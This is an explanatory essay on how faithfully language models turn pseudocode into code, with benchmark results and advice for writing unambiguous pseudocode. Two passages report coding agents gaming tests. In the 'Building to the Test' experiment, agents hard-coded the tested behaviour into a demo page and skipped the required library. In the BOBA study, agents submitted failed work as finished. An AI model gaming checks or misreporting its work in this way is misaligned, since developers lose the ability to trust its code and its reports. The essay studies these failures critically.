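# Whether code that language models write from pseudocode keeps the author's intended logic, and how to check

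## Pseudocode, intention and code

Pseudocode describes a procedure in structured plain language that computers do not run directly. It borrows its structure from programming languages, mainly the words for loops and conditions, and states the rest in ordinary sentences. Programmers use it to plan programs, and textbooks use it to present algorithms to readers who work in different languages. It has no standard grammar. *Code Semantic Zooming* (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, 2025) notes that existing styles follow practical guidance for particular purposes, such as teaching, and that people can often resolve the resulting inconsistencies, but a language model may misinterpret them.

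Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, have given pseudocode a second use. A developer can write a function's logic as pseudocode and have a model translate it into Python or Go. The usual alternative is a short request in prose. Ba and colleagues give the example "Implement a 2048 game with AI support" (2048 is a puzzle in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles), which doesn't specify whether the AI should play the game itself or give hints to a human player. Pseudocode with separate branches for human and automatic play removes this ambiguity. The grammar that Ba and colleagues propose consists of a one-sentence goal followed by a series of steps. Each step is either an English sentence or an if, while or for block whose condition is also an English sentence. This makes the branching and the order of the steps explicit,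 but the wording of each step is as vague or precise as the author makes it.

Developers who work this way describe it as a division of labour in which they make the decisions and the model writes the syntax. In *Write the Pseudocode, Let the LLM Type*, James Phoenix recounts asking Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to "build a worker". He wanted a loop that keeps running, but Codex produced a command-line tool, which someone has to invoke. He then wrote fifty to a hundred lines of English comments that specified the loop, its stopping conditions, the output format and the error handling, and the model returned 63 lines of TypeScript that he was happy with.

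His own example also shows where that division becomes unclear. One comment asked that in every ten iterations X% should be of a custom type. The model wrote a function that divides the percentage by ten and rounds the result to a whole number of slots. A setting of 25% therefore produces three custom items in ten, and a setting of 4% never produces any. Phoenix presents the function as the kind of fiddly arithmetic that a model should take over, and for multiples of ten it does exactly what the comment asks. For many other settings, the rounding amounts to a decision about the program's behaviour, but neither the comment nor the code marks it as one. It is also hard to tell from a single case how much the pseudocode contributed to the better result; *Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of translation, notes that little evidence so far isolates the effect of pseudocode.

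### The older dispute over ordinary language

The idea of developing a program from a description in plainer words is much older than language models. In 1971 Niklaus Wirth described programming, as distinct from coding, as a sequence of design decisions that split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures, with each step refining the specification. In that method the programmer makes all the decisions. A developer who gives pseudocode to a model stops refining partway, and the generated code contains the decisions the developer had not yet made.

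People debated programming in natural language long before anyone could try it. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argues that it would not simply shift work from people to machines. Supporters saw it as a way to escape the constant care that formal notation demands, since computers carry out even obviously mistaken instructions. Dijkstra replies that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can easily increase the labour on both sides. He thinks formal notation helps the person writing it, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary prose. He considered it a significant improvement that high-level languages produced error messages for many silly mistakes that had previously led to wrong answers. In an earlier note, on a compiler for "plain English", Dijkstra worried that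 a checker who understood the problem but knew nothing of programming would see familiar words, recognise the problem and be satisfied. Both objections concern unnoticed mistakes, and both apply to pseudocode, which is easy to read and which a model will turn into running code even where a sentence is muddled.

### What a compiler guarantees

Language models are often compared to compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, says the metaphor is common and appeals to people because in both cases someone describes a program and gets an executable back. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, objects that the two tools come with different guarantees. A compiler may pick registers or reorganise a loop, but the definition of the language determines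 what the program does, and if the compiled program does something else, the compiler has a bug. A model has no comparable guarantee, since it produces a program that is likely given the text, and the same request may yield a different program the next day.

Trail of Bits treats this variability as the main difference between a language model and a compiler. Alperen Keles instead argues that even a model that never made things up and always returned a plausible implementation would differ from a compiler, because ordinary language has no precise semantics and many distinct programs satisfy the same request. Programmers who move to a language with automatic memory management also give up control, over when the machine frees memory, but the language definition limits that loss. A request in English has no such limit, so the data model, the edge cases and the behaviour on errors are all left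 open.

The test case in the Trail of Bits essay supports Keles better than it supports the argument from variability. Three models of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) translated into Python a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three gave the same answer. C integers have a maximum, and the C language leaves undefined what happens when an addition goes past it, whereas Python integers simply grow. The essay counts this as a change of meaning that the models missed, but the Python function agrees with the C function on every input for which C defines a result. However, the C developer may have relied on how one particular compiler handled the overflow, which the source text doesn't record. The essay concedes that the models could not have recovered that intention, even though their translations agreed.

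A compiler applies its rules even when they are strange. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave 11 models programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked them, among other tasks, to predict the final values of the variables. Under the usual rules, accuracy reached up to 90%. They then swapped the meanings of common operators, so that the plus sign subtracted and the minus sign added. With altered meanings and more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. Predicting what a program does is a different task from writing one, so these figures do not apply directly to pseudocode, but they are a reason for caution when an author gives a common word an unusual meaning. If "month" means a four-week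 accounting period, for example, defining it once at the top of the text may not be enough for the model to use that meaning throughout the code.

Under what condition would a model act like a stage in a compiler? Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, give an exact answer. Let pre(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) that the text allows o as the output for x. The text is unambiguous if

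for all x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂.

In words, any two outputs that the text allows for the same input are equal. A second condition requires at least one allowed output for every permitted input, which rules out self-contradictory texts. Their example is the maximum of a non-empty list of integers. The two statements "r is in the list" and "every x in the list is at most r" allow exactly one r, without saying how to find it. Dropping the first statement would allow any number at least as large as the maximum, and dropping the second would allow any element of the list.

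Djinnlang, an experimental language, requires the developer to write formal constraints instead of pseudocode sentences. A model then writes the implementation along with proofs, and a separate program checks them. The model's output can vary in method and speed but not in results. *Linguine* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, a restricted English that a conventional compiler translates by fixed rules, but authors instinctively used the passive voice, adverbs and inverted conditionals, none of which the grammar accepts.

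### A commission function and its errors

Ordinary pseudocode comes with no such guarantee. Suppose a shop pays its sales agent a commission on the orders of a given period, and the developer writes:

```
commission(orders, start, end, rate):
    total = 0
    for each order dated from start to end:
        if refunded, skip it
        fee = amount × rate, rounded to cents
        total = total + fee
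    return total
```

The author has more in mind than these lines contain. The period includes its end day, half a cent rounds up, and if a customer returns part of an order, the agent still earns commission on the amount the shop keeps. These rules are part of the intended logic, which is the behaviour the author wants on every input the program may meet, whether or not the author wrote it down. The author tries to express that logic in pseudocode, the model translates the pseudocode into code, and either step can introduce an error.

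A *gap* is a point where the pseudocode allows several behaviours but the author wants only one. For example, at a rate of 5%, an order of 2.50 earns 0.125. "Rounded to cents" allows 0.13 if ties go up, or 0.12 if ties go to the even digit, as they do in Python's built-in rounding function. Either way the code is faithful to the pseudocode, but it matches the author's intention only by chance. "From start to end" leaves another gap because it doesn't specify whether orders from the end day count. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) reports a case in which pseudocode with ambiguous boundaries led a model to write a Go loop that counts from zero up to and including the length of a list, which is one step too many.

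A *departure* is a point where the code does something that the pseudocode clearly excludes. For example, the model's code might add up the unrounded fees and round only the total. The fees on three orders of 2.50 would then come to 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. The pseudocode rounds inside the loop, so the author expects three fees of 0.13, or 0.39 in total. Under the other tie rule, the total would be three times 0.12, or 0.36. No reading of the pseudocode gives 0.38, and a reviewer can see this by comparing it with the code, without asking the author.

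A *misstatement* is a point where the pseudocode clearly specifies something the author does not want. An order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded should earn 5% of the remaining 6.00, which is 0.30. As written, the loop skips the order and the fee is 0. If "refunded" is read as refunded in full, the order passes the check and the next line charges 5% of the whole 10.00, which is 0.50. Neither reading gives 0.30, so this is a misstatement rather than a gap. A perfectly faithful translation reproduces the mistake, and a proof that the code matches the text would still succeed. The unambiguity condition does not rule out misstatements either, because a text can allow exactly one output for every input and still allow the wrong one. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge this when they promise to enforce the programmer's will as the programmer wrote it down.

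Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write I(d) for the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a description d, and P* for the program that the author intends. They call d underspecified when I(d) contains P* and at least one program that behaves differently from it. Such a description has a gap. If the model returns a program outside I(d), the code contains a departure. If P* itself lies outside I(d), the description contains a misstatement. Their definition does not cover misstatements, because it assumes that P* is always in I(d).

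Any of these errors can cause a *silent divergence*, a difference between what the code does and the intended logic that raises no error and fails no existing check. Suppose the developer tests the function on two orders of 10.00 and 20.00 from the middle of the period, neither of them refunded. The correct commission is 1.50, but code that uses the wrong tie rule, rounds only the total, or drops partly refunded orders also returns 1.50. The test passes and the function goes into use, and the agent's pay is then sometimes off by a cent, or by the whole fee for an order when the customer returns part of it.

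### The intent gap

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term *intent gap* for the whole difference between what a user means and what a program does. The term covers departures and misstatements as well as gaps in the pseudocode. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one developer wants 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number. Another wants 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A typical model response keeps one copy of each, so the developer who wanted the other result gets code that runs and looks right but returns the wrong list.

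Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls such code plausible by construction but not correct by construction. He grants that the intent gap has always existed in software engineering, but argues that models widen it because they produce code faster than people can review it and because the code's fluency makes its errors harder to spot than those in handwritten code. He also argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. This affects every method of checking. A developer can restate the commission rules as tests or formal constraints, and tools can then check the code against them, but the author still has to confirm that half a cent rounds up.

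When a text allows two programs, a model may write the same one every time, so repeated runs don't always reveal the ambiguity. Several published methods rely on differences between runs to detect it. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One of their tasks asks for the maximum of a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings. The models consistently interpreted this as the largest number of any type, while the task's tests require the largest integer.

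Richter and Papadakis made the descriptions of entry-level Python tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, then sampled ten programs for each task. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way on the test inputs and were wrong. With the original descriptions, this happened on roughly one task in ten. The rate may well be lower for careful pseudocode and a current model, since the study used deliberately flawed prose and models from 2025. Even so, agreement among the ten programs is poor evidence that the text has no gap. Whoever wrote the commission function's pseudocode could ask ten times, get code that rounds ties to the even digit every time, and have no reason to suspect that the pseudocode didn't specify how to round ties.

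## How often models implement pseudocode correctly

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often models implement pseudocode as its author intended. In such an experiment, people would write pseudocode for programs they want, a model would turn it into code, and the same people would judge the code by what they had in mind. Existing studies start from working programs. Someone describes a program in pseudocode, a model translates the description back into code, and the researchers run tests on the result. They usually report pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt.

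### From lines to whole programs

In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) tested how often the translation software of the time turned pseudocode into correct C++. They collected 18,356 C++ solutions to the easiest problems on a competitive programming site and had 59 crowdworkers describe them line by line. The descriptions stay close to the code, for example "set min_i to j if A[min_i] > A[j]". A neural network trained on these pairs then proposed code for each line. To grade a proposed line, the researchers substituted it for the correct line in the original program and ran the tests. Between 84 and 87% of the lines passed. When they assembled whole programs from the network's first choice for every line, only about a quarter passed.

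Length accounts for most of this drop. The programs average 14.7 lines, and if each line had an independent 85% chance of being right, about 9% of programs of that length would have no wrong lines. The measured shares were higher, at 18% on new problems and 32% on descriptions by new crowdworkers, presumably because errors cluster in difficult programs and many programs are shorter than average. The success rate per program matters more to an author than the rate per line, because the author needs the whole program to be correct.

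Kulal and colleagues then let the system try up to 100 combinations of candidate lines and keep one that passed a few public tests. This raised the success rate on additional hidden tests to 44.7%. In *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) gained another ten percentage points with 100 candidates by choosing a plausible overall program structure before filling in the lines.

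Most of the failures in 2019 were easy to notice, since 88.7% of the failed attempts did not compile. One description contained the condition "if s is half", where s is a piece of text and the program should compare it with the word "half". The network wrote code that divided s by two instead. The compiler rejected this because C++ cannot divide text, but it would have accepted the same mistake if s were a number.

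### Finding the solution and writing it down

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, tested whether language models fail at programming tasks because they can't find a solution or because they can't write it in a given language. Their benchmark, PseudoEval, uses recent problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. For each problem, they took a popular solution in each of Python, C++ and Rust and confirmed that it passed LeetCode's tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then converted each solution into pseudocode, which had to be concise and preserve the code's meaning. The pseudocode could name a standard algorithm without spelling it out, but it could not mention concrete data types or conversions between them.

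Ten models wrote programs from this pseudocode and, for comparison, from the original problem descriptions. Each model made ten attempts per task on 333 problems in each language. Averaged over the ten models, pass@1 was as follows:

| Language | All tasks, from description | All tasks, from pseudocode | Hard tasks, from description | Hard tasks, from pseudocode | Best model, all tasks, from pseudocode |
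|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| C++ | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Rust | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The improvement is large, mostly because the pseudocode contains the solution. The score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the two strongest models, rose only from 0.90 to 0.93 on easy Python tasks, which it could mostly solve unaided, but from 0.20 to 0.79 on hard ones. A developer who writes pseudocode has usually found the solution already, so the remaining failures matter more to them than the comparison with problem descriptions. In Python, one attempt in four still failed on average, and about one in eleven for the best model. In Rust, more than half failed on average, and a quarter for the best model.

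Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores in C++ and Rust to the models being weaker in those languages. Another cause may be that the rules for the pseudocode required it to omit types. A Python programmer can often ignore how many bits an integer has or whether it can be negative, but a C++ or Rust programmer has to decide, so the models had to make these choices themselves. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* also lists missing data types among the defects of model-written pseudocode. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from gaps in the pseudocode, and the scores don't distinguish these from errors in writing Rust.

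Wu and colleagues also removed 22 tasks from the benchmark, about 2% of the total, because none of the models passed them in ten attempts. They attribute these failures to DeepSeek-R1, whose pseudocode misstated the logic of the original program, for instance by adding a condition. Counting these tasks as failures would lower the averages by only one or two points. But the scores cover only pseudocode that at least one model could implement successfully, and an author can't be sure that a first draft meets that standard.

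The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The only commercial one is GPT-4o-mini, and several of the others have fewer than ten billion parameters because Wu and colleagues wanted to study models that are easy to run locally. Success varied greatly with model size. In Python, a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 0.42, while Qwen scored 0.91 from the same kind of pseudocode. Current models very probably do better than the best of these, but it is unknown by how much.

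### Pseudocode written by people

For 55 of the C++ tasks, Wu and colleagues also had six developers, each with more than five years of C++ experience, write pseudocode from the existing solutions. Two colleagues checked every description. The ten models reached an average pass@1 of 0.53 from the developers' pseudocode, compared with 0.62 from DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode for the same tasks. The developers used slightly fewer lines than DeepSeek-R1 but about a quarter more tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

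Programs written from the human pseudocode compiled more often than those written from DeepSeek-R1's version, 90% of the time against 86%. But 37 in every 100 compiled and then failed the tests, compared with 24 in 100 from DeepSeek-R1's. With Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, almost every program from human pseudocode compiled, and 35% failed the tests. In 2019 the compiler caught most bad translations, but with a strong model it catches almost none.

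Even with ten attempts at each task, Qwen produced at least one passing program for only 71% of the tasks from the human descriptions, compared with 87% from DeepSeek-R1's. Qwen could evidently write most of the programs it kept getting wrong from the human descriptions, which suggests that those descriptions were incomplete, misleading or wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that people and models express things differently and take different things for granted, but they did not test this explanation.

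The experiment gives limited support for having a model write the pseudocode instead of the author. The advantage of nine percentage points amounts to about five of the 55 tasks. It was also uneven, with GPT-4o-mini rising from 0.60 to 0.78 while two of the weakest models showed almost no difference. The filter probably favoured DeepSeek-R1 a little, because at least one model had to succeed with its pseudocode, and the human pseudocode apparently didn't have to meet that condition. But the filter removed only one task in fifty, so it can't explain the whole difference.

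A more basic problem is that DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct program. An author who is about to write the commission function has only an idea of it, and a model that drafts the pseudocode from a short request has to guess about ties and partial refunds, just as a model that writes the code would. The developers in the experiment were also, unusually, describing finished code by someone else. They could look up every detail, and colleagues could compare the description with the code. An author who writes from memory or from a plan lacks that help, so 0.53 may overstate how well human pseudocode works as a source, even though it is low for a current model.

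The result suggests that a description that is clear to an experienced colleague can still be unsuitable for a model. An author might compare the pseudocode with a model's restatement of it, but would have to read the restatement closely, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes changed the logic even when converting working code.

### High adherence and failed tests

LeetCode exercises are puzzles, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover business logic. *Pseudo2CodeQA* is somewhat closer to everyday work. Its 300 tasks adapt programming patterns from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, including validation, scheduling and financial calculations. The reference programs range from about 8 lines for easy tasks to 45 for hard ones. The benchmark comes with a pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. The pipeline writes pseudocode from a problem description, writes Python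 from the description and the pseudocode, then generates and runs tests.

Two people rated the pipeline's programs for 100 tasks on scales from 1 to 5, including one for adherence, or how closely the code follows the pseudocode.

| Difficulty | Test pass rate | Correctness | Adherence to pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 4.99 | 4.96 |
| Medium | 86% | 4.88 | 4.83 |
| Hard | 71% | 4.69 | 4.70 |
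| Overall | 84.6% | 4.85 | 4.83 |

On hard tasks the pass rate is 26 points lower than on easy ones, while adherence falls by only about a quarter of a point. The two measures can differ this way because an adherence rating reflects every step that the code gets right, whereas a test fails if the final result is wrong. For example, the version of the commission function that rounds only the total has the right loop, date filter, refund check and multiplication, and one misplaced rounding step. A reader could reasonably rate its adherence 4, but it still fails a test with three orders of 2.50.

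If 71 of 100 programs passed and were rated 5, and the other 29 failed and were rated 4, the average rating would be 4.71.

Code can follow the pseudocode perfectly and still fail a test, because the pseudocode may contain a misstatement or a gap, or the test itself may be wrong. *Pseudo2CodeQA* doesn't report how many failures had each cause, so an author can't tell from the table whether to distrust the translation or the pseudocode.

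The ratings also may not measure adherence separately from correctness. In the table, the two scores never differ by more than 0.05. When GPT-5 rated 17 models and the pipeline on the same scales, the scores differed by at most 0.06 in every case. If raters had judged adherence and correctness separately, they should have found at least some programs that followed a faulty text or solved the task in a way the text excluded. In the human study, each rater also saw a different set of 50 tasks, so there is no way to check whether they would have agreed.

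The pass rates also need some caution. *Pseudo2CodeQA* defines the test pass rate as the percentage of individual tests that a program passes, so the share of programs that pass all their tests can be no higher than the figures in the table and is probably lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the benchmark's problem descriptions, pseudocode, reference programs and tests. People ran every reference program and corrected errors, so the programs and tests probably agree, but both can contain the same mistake if the model misunderstood the task. The model receives the finished code when it writes the tests, so it may treat whatever the code does as the expected result.

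Like PseudoEval, the benchmark's published results do not show what pseudocode adds for an author who would otherwise write prose. The benchmark could have tested this, because it accepts the problem description alone, the pseudocode alone, or both together, but the published tables do not compare these inputs. They compare the full pipeline, which scored 4.78 overall in GPT-5's ratings, with direct generation by the same model, which scored 4.31. The pipeline adds the pseudocode, the generated tests and the verification step all at once, so these scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from the pseudocode.

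### Existing codebases and newer models

Both benchmarks use small, self-contained tasks. In a real project, the new function has to fit existing code, and the pseudocode rarely mentions all of it. For example, the correct way to implement "skip refunded orders" depends on how the shop's database records a refund. No published study appears to test how well 2026 models implement pseudocode within existing code, but a few experiments are similar in some respects.

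Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, asked models to implement 100 functions from algorithm descriptions in 36 research papers on language processing, working inside the papers' own code repositories. These descriptions mix prose and formulas and are often less explicit than good pseudocode. The researchers measured understanding and execution separately. To measure understanding, they had the model mark each step of its program with a comment, and GPT-4o matched these comments with the steps of a reference solution. The score also included how data flows between the steps. Execution counted as correct only if the program gave the reference results on all ten test cases.

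Given only the description and the function's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs, the models averaged 0.73 for understanding, but all scored below 0.10 for execution. Syntax errors appeared in 80% of the programs. The models did not know which functions the repository offered. When the models could search the repository and the papers and run their code, syntax errors fell to 25% and average execution accuracy rose to 0.24, with a best score of 0.39 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half of the programs had no syntax errors but still did not produce a correct result.

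Xiang and colleagues then compared every description with the original code, listed the details that were missing or inconsistent, and gave these lists to three of the models. The missing details included settings, how to handle division by zero and how to split the data. With the lists, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.22 to 0.47, while the other two models gained only 0.04 or 0.05. Incomplete text therefore accounted for a large share of DeepSeek-V3's failures, while the other two had more trouble with the implementation itself.

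A survey of automated research, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), reports a similar top score on ResearchCodeBench, where the best model solved 37.3% of 212 tasks from machine-learning papers. Of all errors, 58.6% were semantic, meaning the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour.

Newer models do much better on ordinary software changes with carefully written specifications. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as coding agents, which edit files and run tests until they judge the task done. The requests came from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, and the agents completed 95% on average when they handled them one at a time. This is the best available indication of what current models can do in a real repository, but the conditions were favourable. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote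 the specifications in prose, with access to the developers' tests. Cuadron and Gupta looked for behaviour that the tests required but the text omitted, and models from three families had to accept each text. Few authors check their pseudocode for gaps this way.

As with SPoC's lines of code, a 95% success rate on single requests gives too favourable a picture for an author who hands over one piece of pseudocode after another. Cuadron and Gupta arranged the requests in chains of 20, each of which built on the code the agent had left behind. Only 51% of the chains ended with all tests passing, and in only 39% did every request succeed right away without breaking earlier work. That 39% is about what one would expect if each request failed independently 4.5% of the time, which would leave 40% of chains free of failures. The agents did not see the hidden test results and submitted the failed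 requests as finished.

### Why a pass rate does not measure intention

All of these scores count passed tests. Let P be the generated program, P* again the intended one, and t(x) the result that a test expects for the input x. The two properties in question are:

- P passes the tests if P(x) = t(x) for every input x in the tests.
- P preserves the intended logic if P(x) = P*(x) for every permitted input x.

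A program that preserves the intended logic passes only if the tests are correct, meaning t(x) = P*(x) for every tested input x. A program that passes may still be wrong on any input the tests leave out, as with the commission function, whose test covered two ordinary orders.

PseudoEval's tests check whether a program solves the original LeetCode problem, not whether it follows the pseudocode. A model can therefore pass by recognising the problem and using its own method, or by silently correcting a mistake in the pseudocode. A model that faithfully reproduces the mistake fails. Correcting the mistake is helpful in puzzles with one correct answer, but in business code a rule that looks like a mistake may be deliberate, such as a fee that a shop waives for a single customer. A model that "corrects" such a rule departs from the pseudocode.

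Code can pass most of its tests and still violate the author's intentions when the text and the tests omit the same requirements. For *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed constraints from the wording of 49 small programming problems and turned those constraints into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed more than 92% of the visible tests but violated the hidden constraints in 54.5% and 63.5% of problems respectively. The same can happen when an author writes both the pseudocode and the tests and forgets partial refunds in each. These percentages do not estimate how often models misread ordinary pseudocode, because the researchers removed the information on purpose and no model could have known all of it.

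*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) helps show whether a complete specification and a thorough set of tests would close the gap, because its experiment came close to providing both. The researchers asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in another web framework. The original program served as the specification, so the intended behaviour was not open to interpretation, and 222 tests compared the new table with the original. The written task also required a reusable library that other programs could call. Tests can observe the library only through a demonstration page that uses it.

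In six runs the agents could not use the tests, and they delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the twelve runs in which the agents could use the tests while working, eleven passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had written at least part of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests but contained no library.

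The experiment covers a single task and 18 runs, so it is only weak evidence of how common this is. It does show that code can score almost perfectly while clearly departing from the written request, because the requirement was about where the code for the table's behaviour should be, and the tests checked only the behaviour itself. Ma and colleagues found the difference by reading the code, and confirmed it by disabling the library's functions for resizing columns. With those functions disabled, one of the GPT-5.5 deliveries still passed all 29 resizing tests.

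## Writing pseudocode that leaves fewer choices open

An author can prevent many errors before the model writes any code by finding the lines of pseudocode that allow two different programs and rewriting them to allow only the intended one. The author has to look for these lines in the text, because running the model repeatedly doesn't reliably reveal them. Richter and Papadakis found that a model may repeat the same wrong interpretation in every run.

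*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a requirement ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible interpretations require different outputs for some input. An author can check each line of pseudocode by looking for such an input, called a distinguishing input. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return items "filtered by" a threshold, which could mean keeping the items above the threshold or keeping the rest. With a threshold of 10 and the items 5 and 20, the first interpretation returns 20 and the second returns 5. The author can remove the ambiguity by writing "keep only the items greater than the threshold".

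The criterion helps only with readings that someone would think of. "Return the product of the digits" plainly means all the digits, though Yang and colleagues also count it as vague because the author may want only the odd ones. An author who wanted only the odd digits has misstated the task, and looking for second readings won't uncover the mistake. Working out the result for 3526 by hand probably would, since the product is 180 with all the digits and 15 with only the odd ones.

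### Faults in pseudocode that models wrote

The most detailed study of faulty pseudocode looks at pseudocode written by models rather than people. In *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models translate programs between six languages. In one condition, the model translated the program directly. In another, it first described the program in pseudocode and then wrote the new program from that description alone. The 9,690 translation tasks came from solutions to 323 LeetCode problems, each solved in all six languages. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, were fairly small or are now old. The table gives pass@10, averaged over the models.

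| Route | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92% | 83% | 62% |
| Through the model's own pseudocode | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| Through pseudocode by DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Five direct attempts and five through the model's own pseudocode | 96% | 89% | 69% |

Using pseudocode as an intermediate step made results worse, but not when a stronger model wrote the pseudocode. The quality of the pseudocode therefore seems to explain most of the loss.

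Chen and colleagues examined 100 tasks in which all ten attempts that went through pseudocode failed and more than half of the direct attempts succeeded. The pseudocode was wrong in 66% of these tasks, lacked necessary information in 27% and was ambiguous in 17%, with some tasks in more than one category. In one of the wrong descriptions, the original program added a number to a running sum if the number was no larger than the sum, and otherwise replaced the sum with the number. The model described this as taking the larger of the old sum and the old sum plus the number. If the sum is 2 and the next number is 5, the original gives 5 and the description gives 7.

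These percentages probably don't apply to pseudocode written by people. The largest category is misreadings of an existing program, and someone writing pseudocode for a new function has no program to misread. The missing information partly results from the instructions, which came from PseudoEval and excluded types and the details of common algorithms. The sample also contains only clear failures, so it doesn't show how often a model writes correct code from ambiguous pseudocode. The individual examples are more useful, because people write the same kinds of sentences.

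Errors in pseudocode are also hard to correct when a model turns it into code. Saha, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models*, checked 250 pieces of model-written pseudocode and found 32 that were wrong. None of the 32 led to a correct program when the model had only the pseudocode. Fifteen did when the model could also see the original program, but a new function has no original program to show it.

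### Boundaries and grouping

Chen and colleagues found ambiguous lines such as "for i from 0 to length of nums", which led to the Go loop that runs one step too far. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model wrote the line to describe a Rust loop that stops before the length. For a list of three numbers, the Rust loop visits positions 0, 1 and 2, but the Go loop also visits position 3, which doesn't exist. If the Go loop reads the number at that position, the program stops with an error. If it only adds up the positions, it returns 6 instead of 3 without an error.

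The Go loop was a reasonable reading, since textbook pseudocode usually includes the upper limit. Elsewhere in the same study, a model used "from 1 to n - 1" for a loop that includes n - 1. Authors therefore can't count on either convention. They can write "for each number in nums" to avoid stating a limit or, where the position matters, "for i = 0, 1, ..., length - 1" to show exactly where the loop ends.

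Dates are harder because a day is itself a period. Even if the commission function's author specifies that the end day counts, a program can compare dates, or it can compare exact times and treat the end day as midnight at its start. If the period ends on 31 March, the first program includes an order placed at 15:00 that day and the second leaves it out. Time zones create a similar problem, because 23:30 on 31 March in UTC is already 1 April in Berlin. The author can settle both points by writing "each order placed on or after the start day and before the day after the end day, in the shop's time zone". With this wording, consecutive months neither overlap nor leave out any orders.

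Spoken arithmetic leaves the grouping open. Qwen's model described the Java expression a + (k - 1) / a - 1 as "a + integer division of (k - 1) by a - 1". It then wrote JavaScript that divides by a - 1, where the original divides by a and subtracts 1 afterwards. For a = 3 and k = 11, the original gives 3 + 3 - 1 = 5, while the translation gives 3 + 5 = 8. For a = 1 the translation divides by zero, which in JavaScript produces infinity and no error message. According to Chen and colleagues, showing the model the original program alongside the pseudocode did not prevent errors of this kind. Naming the intermediate result does:

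```
q = (k - 1) / a, with the fraction dropped
return a + q - 1
```

The first line also specifies how integer division handles negative numbers. Java drops the fraction, so -7 divided by 2 gives -3, but the JavaScript program rounds down and gives -4.

### Number types, overflow and rounding

In some languages, a program can fail because the pseudocode doesn't specify a number's type. Wu and colleagues describe a function that goes through a list from the last element to the first. The pseudocode sets pos to the last position, loops while pos is at least 0 and subtracts 1 each time. In Rust, the length of a list is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, and a position calculated from it has the same type unless the programmer converts it. Subtracting 1 when pos is 0 either stops the program with an error or, in release builds, changes pos to the largest possible value, so the condition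 "pos is at least 0" never ends the loop.

Of the models Wu and colleagues tested, only Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model accounted for this by converting pos to a signed integer. A one-element list is enough to tell the two programs apart, provided the loop runs at all. An experienced Rust programmer could infer from the condition that pos has to reach -1, but the author can make this explicit by writing "pos is signed and ends at -1". "Go through the list from last to first" is better still, because the model can then write the loop without an index.

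Large numbers also cause trouble. Suppose a program adds up a shop's sales in cents with the line "total = total + amount", and the shop makes two sales of 15 million currency units each. Python gives the correct total. Java's standard integer type holds at most 2,147,483,647 cents, or about 21.5 million currency units, so the Java total comes out as about minus 12.95 million, again without an error. The author can prevent this without knowing each language's types. Writing "Total is in whole cents and may reach 100 billion" gives the model enough information to choose a suitable type.

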